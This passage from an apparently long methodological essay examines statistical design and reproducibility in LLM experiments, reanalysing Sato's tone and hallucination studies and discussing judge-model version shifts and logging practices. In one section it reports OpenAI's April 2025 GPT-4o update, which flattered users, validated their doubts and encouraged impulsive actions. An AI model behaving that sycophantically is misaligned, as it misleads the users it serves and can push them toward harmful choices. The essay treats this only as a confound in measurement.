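Emotional wording may have an effect despite the larger p-values. On the Tsun-Dere scale, the estimated difference between the fused prompt and the control is still 1.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 3.6. If the true difference were 1.3 points, an experiment with three responses per prompt and this much variation would fail to reach significance about half the time.

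There is also some evidence that the effect may be real, since all three fused responses scored higher than all three control responses on both scales. If the prompts made no difference, any three of the six responses would be equally likely to score highest. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, so the chance of this result is 1 in 20, or 0.05. With three responses per prompt, this test cannot give a probability below 0.05, however large the difference.

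### The hallucination study, response by response

In the hallucination study, o3 rated three responses to the fused tarot prompt and two to the separate one, again five times each. The table shows results for four of the target models. The p-values in the second column are Sato's. The last three columns were newly calculated from his scores, with ρ estimated from the fused prompt alone.

| Target model | p-value, all ratings | Fused, average per response | Separate, average per response | p-value, response averages | ρ | Effective sample size of 15 ratings |
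|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0007 | 7.0, 6.6, 3.0 | 2.8, 4.0 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 3.4 |
| o3 | 0.00005 | 5.6, 5.0, 3.4 | 2.8, 2.4 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.006 | 2.8, 3.4, 3.0 | 2.6, 2.2 | 0.054 | 0 | 15 |
| DeepSeek | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.4, 8.4, 7.4 | 3.2, 3.0 | 0.0015 | 0.34 | 6.4 |

GPT-4o's result changes the most. Two of its responses to the fused prompt scored around 7, but the third scored 3.0, lower than one of the two responses to the separate prompt. o3 rated that third response between 2 and 4 every time, so its low average probably wasn't a scoring accident. GPT-4o may sometimes question the premise of the fused prompt and sometimes play along. Three responses are too few to estimate how often it does either, and the 15 ratings carry little more information than three would.

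DeepSeek's difference is still clear. Its responses to the fused prompt differ by at most one point, while the gap between the prompts is 4.6 points. The exact p-value of 0.0015 is less certain, because it assumes that the response averages follow a normal distribution, and five numbers are too few to check that. Counting arrangements, as in the tone study, cannot give a p-value below 0.1 here, because there are only ten ways to choose three responses from five.

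Pseudoreplication doesn't always exaggerate the evidence so badly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the averages of the fused responses differ no more than one would expect from the fluctuations in o3's ratings, so the estimate of ρ is 0. But an experimenter can't assume in advance that ρ is 0, and an estimate from three responses could easily be wrong.

The comparisons between target models need the same treatment. The difference between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the fused prompt remains clear (p ≈ 0.004), but the p-value for GPT-4o against DeepSeek rises from 0.0005 to 0.11.

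The models together provide better evidence than most of them do alone. The fused prompt scored higher than the separate one in all five models that received both, including DeepSeek-R1. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of five increases would be 1 in 32, or about 0.03. This calculation treats the five models as independent, although two come from OpenAI and two from DeepSeek.

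### One-tailed tests and multiple comparisons

All these p-values are one-tailed. With two-tailed tests, the Tone Phase difference between the fused prompt and the control would have a p-value of about 0.054, and o3's difference about 0.08. DeepSeek's result and the difference between the two Gemini models would still be significant. Without a dated record of the prediction, readers can't check that an experimenter chose the direction beforehand.

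Running more tests also raises the chance of a false positive. Sato's hallucination study compares 19 pairs of conditions or models. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0026 here. DeepSeek's result meets this threshold with a one-tailed test (p = 0.0015) but narrowly misses it with a two-tailed test (p = 0.003).

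If the correction covered only the five comparisons between fused and separate prompts, the threshold would be 0.01 and DeepSeek would pass either way. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends deciding in advance which tests belong together. It also recommends reporting every prompt variant tried, including abandoned ones.

### Prompts are a sample too

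More responses would fix the problem at the middle level of sampling, but not at the top. Additional responses from Monday to the emotional fused prompt would provide evidence only about that prompt. To support a claim about emotional wording in general, the experimenter needs a sample of emotional prompts, with each prompt as one experimental unit.

Psycholinguists had this argument in the 1970s. They would test many people on a short list of words or sentences and then draw conclusions about language in general, although their statistics allowed only for differences between the people. Herbert Clark objected in 1973 that words and sentences also differ from one another, so the analysis must treat them as samples too. He called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because it treats the chosen words as if they were the only ones of interest. Forster and Dickinson's simulations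 in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that tests which allowed for only one of these sources of variation could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the argument to language models. If an experimenter compares prompts using one response each, random variation between responses can look like an effect of the wording. The paper recommends sampling repeatedly and using a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that separately estimates how much of the variation comes from the prompts, the target models and repeated responses from one model.

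*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a test and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently. Sato's results describe particular prompts, while his conclusions about conceptual fusion apply to the wider population of similar prompts.

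When several responses belong to the same prompt or test question, researchers can also use clustered standard errors, which allow for the similarity within each group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) worked out how to do this for language models. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such analyses, cites that paper when warning that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. In Sato's data, the standard error of GPT-4o's average for the fused tarot prompt rises from 0.52 to 1.27 when the ratings are grouped by response. No correction could account for variation between prompts, because each condition has only one prompt.

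Berg and colleagues' study of reported experience did better at the middle level, with 50 separate trials per condition. At the top level, it used five versions of the inducing prompt. Those five versions, not the 50 trials, are its evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one particular text.

The number of independent observations also depends on how many models are tested. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that responses from one model share the same parameters and training, so they can't be treated as responses from different participants. The tone study tested only Monday, so its conclusion about "current LLMs" rests on a sample of one.

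### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an experimenter can afford 180 calls per condition, where a call is either one response from the target model or one rating from the scoring model. The tone study used 18 calls for each prompt with GPT-4o as the scoring model. With P prompts, R responses to each prompt and M ratings of each response, the number of calls is PR + PRM. The standard error of the condition's average has the same form as in the earlier calculation for several wordings, with a third term for the ratings:

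standard error = √(A/P + B/(P × R) + W/(P × R × M))

A is the variance between prompts, and B and W are the variances between responses and between ratings, as before. GPT-4o's Tsun-Dere scores for all nine responses in the tone study suggest that B is about 0.25 and W is about 0.66. The study can't provide a value for A, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.25.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Ratings per response | Standard error |
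|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |

Both single-prompt designs have a large error, and the error would not be visible in their results, because one prompt is not enough to estimate A.

The last design has the smallest error, but it requires writing and checking 90 prompts for each condition. It also can't separate the three sources of variation, because each prompt has only one response and each response has only one rating. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about single-run designs, whose noise floor can't be computed from their own data.

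Twenty prompts per condition, with three responses each and two ratings per response, would be a reasonable compromise. The experimenter would average the six ratings for each prompt and compare these averages between conditions. This design would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.6 points with a two-tailed test. If the prompts came in matched pairs, such as an emotional and a neutral version of the same question, the experimenter could instead test the 20 differences within pairs, which would remove the variation the two versions share.

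It would be better to get the two ratings from two different scoring models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed widely about how much the same responses differed, and adding prompts or repeating ratings with only one of them would not remove such a disagreement. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of scoring model was most often the largest source of variation in the applications it examined, while further repetitions mattered much less. The paper recommends a small pilot study that combines several prompts with several scoring models. The experimenter could use the results to replace the assumed variances and recalculate the table.

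The number of ratings doesn't have to be the same for every response. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes collecting more ratings for responses whose scores vary most. In the tone study, the control response, whose scores were erratic, would have got more ratings and the steadier responses fewer. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, applies a similar idea to whole evaluations, sampling only until the estimates are precise or stable enough. In a test with 200 questions and ten planned repetitions of each, this cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, depending on the setting, without changing the overall conclusions.

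The rule for when to stop collecting responses should depend on the precision of the estimate, not on its statistical significance. An experimenter who keeps adding responses until the p-value falls below 0.05 will find far too many differences that don't exist.

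## Can the results be reproduced after the models have changed?

An experimenter who wanted more responses from Monday could not simply continue where Sato stopped, because OpenAI's one-month run of the persona ended on 1 May 2025, the date on the revised tone study. The scoring models can also change or disappear, because the companies that run them decide which versions to offer and for how long. How much this matters depends on what the experimenter wants to repeat.

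### Three kinds of repetition

Rescoring means having a scoring model or human readers score the saved responses again. It tests the scores and needs no access to the target model. Rerunning means sending the original prompts to the same target model again, which tests whether the first responses were typical. A conceptual replication tests the general claim with new prompts and usually other models.

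Sato's papers contain enough material for some of this.

| | Tone study | Hallucination study |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | 3 of 9 responses printed, one per prompt | 6 of 38 responses printed, all to the fused tarot prompt |
| Rerunning | All prompts printed, but not Monday's instructions | All prompts printed |
| Conceptual replication | Possible with any model | Possible with any model |

In the tone study, Sato prints only the first response to each prompt. GPT-4o's scores for the second control response ranged from 3.2 to 8.4, and nobody else can look for a cause in the text because it isn't printed. In the hallucination study, Sato prints each model's first response to the fused tarot prompt and none of the responses to the other two prompts. Another scorer could check whether DeepSeek-R1's response deserves a higher score than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but not whether fusing the two ideas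 raised the scores. Some phrases in these responses are in bold, apparently because the paper discusses them. Anyone rescoring the responses should remove the bold type, which could draw a scoring model's attention to the weakest passages.

Sato gives the full wording of the inducing and scoring prompts, but omits several settings needed to rerun the tests. He worked in chat interfaces, where the company chooses the temperature, the system prompt and the exact version of the model. For the tone study, he gives each model's version only as "April 2025".

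A rerun of the same size might also hit the restrictions Sato encountered. After repeated ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped evaluating responses because of what he calls "model-level restrictions", so it rated only one response per prompt. He does not say whether this was a usage limit or a refusal.

Even a perfect rerun could give quite different numbers. With each response counted once, the gap between the fused prompt and the control on GPT-4o's Tsun-Dere scale was 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. If somebody repeated the experiment at the same size and nothing had changed, the two gaps would typically differ by

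√(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85 points

So a second study that found a gap of 0.5 would not be evidence that a model had changed or that the first result was wrong. Researchers would need a much larger rerun to find out whether either was true.

Conceptual replication doesn't require access to Monday. Sato's conclusions concern language models in general, so they should hold for later models, and a failure to find this would count against them. Berg and colleagues and Ono Filho used the same two-step design but asked different questions, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Sato's.

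### What can change between two runs

Random sampling makes two runs of the same prompt differ. Setting the temperature to 0 removes that source of variation, because the software then always picks the most probable token, but the probabilities can still vary slightly between runs. One common reason is that a server processes many users' requests together and may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the result. For example, with rounding to three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each 0.004 is rounded away, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a small difference like this can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the output may then change too.

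In the essay-grading study, Sunkavalli had 11 models rate the same essays repeatedly at a temperature of 0, and only one model was fully consistent. However, the average scores differed by no more than 9 points on the 1,000-point scale between the two temperature settings.

Memory is another problem with chat products. Sato acknowledges that Gemini keeps past chats when the user opens a new one, but says its ratings were stable. This is weak reassurance, because a scoring model that could draw on its earlier rating of the same text would probably repeat it, making the ratings look more stable than they should. The ratings of the control response were not very stable anyway.

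The company can also rewrite a model's standing instructions without changing the model's name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Instant. Monday differed from ordinary GPT-4o mainly in its standing instructions, so sending Sato's prompts to GPT-4o through the API would test a different system.

Finally, the same name may later refer to a different model. Providers offer aliases, which are names that always refer to the current version. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) records that in July 2026 "deepseek-chat" referred to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither alias switched models during that study, but someone who runs the same code a year later may get two other models without warning.

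### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change of this kind happened while Sato was working. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April that made the model noticeably more eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It announced the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on the night of 29 April according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

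| Date in 2025 | OpenAI | Sato |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Launches Monday | |
| 16 April | | First version of the tone study |
| 22 April | | Japanese version |
| 25 April | Releases the GPT-4o update | |
| 28 April | Begins to withdraw the update | |
| 29 April | Announces the withdrawal | |
| 1 May | Monday's run ends | Revised tone study; hallucination study |

The version of 16 April already included the first response to each prompt and GPT-4o's ratings of it, so the update can't have affected them. The second and third responses appear only in the version of 1 May. Sato may have collected them before, during or after the update, and it is unknown which version of GPT-4o wrote or scored them.

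A more flattering model could have affected the study in two ways, by making Monday warmer and by making GPT-4o more likely to rate responses as warm. Scores did not rise overall, as the first three responses have an average Tsun-Dere score of 7.13 and the six later ones 6.82. But the gap between the fused prompt and the control is 0.58 points among the first responses and 1.68 among the later ones. With so few responses, this difference could easily be chance. It could also be an effect of the update if Sato collected more of the fused responses while the update was active.

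The same uncertainty applies to GPT-4o's results in the hallucination study. Its third response to the fused tarot prompt scored far lower than its first two. VentureBeat reports that the updated model praised virtually any idea a user proposed, so it might well have praised a proposal to predict the future with chemistry and tarot. The score could have dropped because the first two responses came from the updated model and the third from the restored one, but ordinary sampling could also explain the drop. GPT-4o opened its first response by calling the idea "fascinating and original", but this is weak evidence that the updated model wrote it, since Gemini 2.0 Flash called the idea "fascinating and ambitious". Sato does not print the third response or give the dates of the sessions, either of which would help distinguish between the two explanations.

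### When a newer model does the scoring

An experimenter who reruns an old study will often have to use a newer scoring model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested how such a replacement affects the scores. They took 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences, all with human reviewers' judgments available. In each pair of models, an older and a newer version of the same model scored the proposals with identical instructions. The three main pairs were open models, so the researchers could make sure that the model files did not change during the study. They registered their tests in advance.

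They distinguish three ways in which the scores can change. The invented example below shows them for three proposals.

| | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| New version, scale shifted | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| New version, order changed | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| New version, resolution lost | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the scale has only shifted, subtracting 1 from the new scores makes them comparable with the old ones. If the order has changed, no formula can convert one set into the other, so a single version has to score everything. If the model gives every proposal the same score, the experimenter should not use it for this task.

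The next table shows the results for the three pairs. Shifts are in standard deviations of the scores, and a positive shift means the new version was stricter. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and is 1 when they match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The fourth column gives the share of proposals in the old version's top-rated 30% that were not in the new version's.

| Old and new version | Shift | Kendall's tau | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
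|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | −0.33 | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | +0.11 | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | −0.45 | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

It seems hard to predict whether a newer scoring model will be stricter or more lenient than its predecessor. Newer versions of Qwen and Mistral were more lenient, while Gemma's shift was too small to be sure of its direction. In a later comparison of two commercial models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations.

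Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Two proposals picked at random would both get that score 0.93² ≈ 86% of the time, which accounts for the ties. The model still responded to the content of the proposals. It wrote a specific justification for each one, and when the researchers asked it to list defects without giving a score, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Changing the temperature made no difference, but rewording the prompt restored part of the variation in scores. The same model easily distinguished good work from bad on a set of 48 code reviews. The failure therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and material, and good performance on one task doesn't rule it out on another.

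The 59% turnover for Mistral is hard to interpret because so many scores were tied that selecting the top 30% was nearly random. If the selection were completely random, 70% of it would change. The old version was also inconsistent, with a tau of only 0.34 between its own repeated rankings. Zhang and Yang had each version score the proposals twice to measure this background noise. After they subtracted it, the change of version accounted for 12 percentage points of the turnover with Qwen, 35 with Gemma and 14 with Mistral. By this measure, Gemma's update changed the selection most, although its average score changed least.

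Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and strong ones 0.43 higher. The gap between them therefore grew by more than a standard deviation, although the texts were the same. If a new scoring model similarly widened the gap between dry and tender responses, a rerun of the tone study would seem to show a stronger effect of the emotional prompt. To find out whether the scoring model caused the increase, an experimenter would need to score the same saved responses with both versions. The wider gap might even be more accurate, since Gemma 4 separated proposals with known flaws from sound ones much better than Gemma 3 did.

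Zhang and Yang also tested whether the versions disagreed because the newer one knew more. Giving both versions the same list of facts about each proposal reduced the difference between them by only 0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The facts came from another language model and covered few of the flaws that reviewers had found, so better information from experts might still reduce the difference.

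Sunkavalli found that essay grades also shifted between versions in all five comparisons. On the 1,000-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave scores 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 then gave scores 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. In the other three comparisons, scores fell by 19 points, fell by 71 and rose by 125. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students would appear to get much worse. On a ten-point scale, 133 points is 1.3, the same size as the gap between the fused prompt and the control in the tone study.

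Even a uniform shift would invalidate a comparison between, for example, Sato's published control scores and new scores for the fused prompt.

### Repeating a mistake

An experimenter can repeat a study exactly and get the same wrong answer. Ballı describes an example from a study of whether scoring models can tell a faithful answer from an invented one. For each Turkish text, DeepSeek wrote a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one, and three scoring models had to pick the correct one. The scoring model GLM chose correctly in 64% of cases, compared with 96% on an established English test.

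The result looked reliable, appearing first with 50 texts and again with 500. Ballı found a plausible explanation in GLM's training, which seemed to include little Turkish. In a controlled experiment, Gemini then wrote the answers instead of DeepSeek, and GLM's success rate rose from 61% to 100%, suggesting that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing.

Ballı then read some of DeepSeek's answers, which were about two words long. Most were just the beginning of a polite phrase such as "Of course", and in 12% of cases the "wrong" answer was identical to the correct one, so the scoring models had nothing to choose between. The program limited the scoring models, which needed to write only a letter, to five tokens, and it applied the same limit to DeepSeek's answers. Gemini's answers went through a different part of the program that had no such limit.

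Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens and told DeepSeek to leave out the polite openings. The share of usable wrong answers rose from 0% to 98.8%, and GLM's success rate on them rose to 100%. The limit and the prompt changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, but the original effect was clearly false.

The fault also distorted a real effect. DeepSeek, acting as a scoring model, chose between two copies of the same answer, one formatted as a bullet point. It chose the bullet point in 43% of cases when the Turkish answers were one or two words long and in 81% when they were longer than 15 words. Measuring only the truncated answers would have shown a preference in the wrong direction.

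A larger sample and a repeat of the experiment could not expose the fault, because both used the same truncated answers. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw texts from every condition before calculating anything. If a share p of the texts is faulty, the number needed to see at least one faulty text with probability C is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

If 30% of the texts are faulty, a random sample of 13 has a 99% chance of including at least one faulty text, but if 10% are faulty, it takes 44. Average length is another easily checked warning sign. Reasoning models need particular attention because their hidden reasoning can use up the token limit before the answer begins.

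Sato's papers show no sign of this kind of fault, and the responses he prints are complete. But readers can see only nine of the 47 responses in his two studies, even though 47 is few enough to read in an afternoon.

### Making a study repeatable

The surest way to keep a model from changing is to use one with public parameters and record exactly which files the experiment used. Zhang and Yang did this for their three main pairs, so another researcher could run the same versions years later. For a commercial model, the best option is usually a snapshot, a version with a fixed date in its name. This is a weaker guarantee, because outsiders can't check that the provider hasn't changed the snapshot, and the provider can withdraw it. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it graded the English ones. The study's rules, fixed in advance, did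 not allow a substitute, so there are no English results for that model.

Neither option helps with a target like Monday, which existed only inside a company's product. In such cases the saved texts are all that remains, and the experimenter should publish every one. For Sato's studies, that would mean the 47 responses and 250 ratings. Each entry should include:

- the full prompt and the full reply, unedited;
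- the date and time;
- the model's name and whatever version the provider reports;
- the settings, including memory and any persona;
- the number of the run.

Larger studies already do this. Sunkavalli released about 110,000 calls with the providers' technical data, and Zhang and Yang released 14,882. Ballı stored about 17,800 calls so that others can recalculate every result without paying for new ones. The last item on the list prevents a saved rating from being reused when a second rating of the same response is requested. If the program looks up saved replies by model and prompt alone, it returns the first rating again, and the scoring model appears perfectly consistent.

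An experimenter who collects all the control responses in one week and all the others in the next can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of a model update in between. If the experimenter runs both sets of prompts in random order, an update is likely to affect both conditions about equally, and the experimenter can use the dates in the log to compare the results before and after it.

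Sunkavalli used "canaries" to detect model changes during a study. These were 12 essays that every model graded at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, at the change of day and at the end. They are mainly meant to catch a model that still answers but has started to grade differently. In this study they revealed the loss of Claude Sonnet 4, which failed on all 12, though an experimenter would have noticed that without them.

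The number of canaries determines how small a change they can reveal. Since the same texts are scored each time, the experimenter can take the difference for each text and divide the average difference by its standard error:

t = average difference / (s / √m)

Here m is the number of texts and s is the standard deviation of the differences. In Sunkavalli's data, s was between 47 and 104 points. With 20 essays, a shift of 133 points gives a t of at least 5.7, which is clearly significant. The smallest shift, 19 points, gives a t of at most 1.8 with 20 essays, just short of significance, and at most 4.0 with 100. In a simulation, a test with 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time.

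An average can miss the kind of failure that Mistral had, so Zhang and Yang propose a fuller check of about 200 calls before a new scoring model takes over. It uses 48 proposals, some known to be sound and some known to be flawed. The experimenter first checks whether more than half of the scores are identical or the model no longer separates sound proposals from flawed ones. The experimenter then checks whether the ranking has changed more than it does when one version scores twice, and only then whether the scale has shifted. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so they are a starting point for other users. The choice of texts also affects the result. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the 48 selected proposals but 0.11 on the wider set.

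For a study of tone, the canaries could be several versions of each of the three test replies suggested earlier: one cold, one tender and one that changes halfway. They would reveal changes only in the scoring model, so the target model needs its own check. This check requires more responses because the target model's output varies. The experimenter could send the target model the control prompt 20 times at the start of the study and 20 times at the end, then have one fixed scoring model rate all 40 responses in random order.
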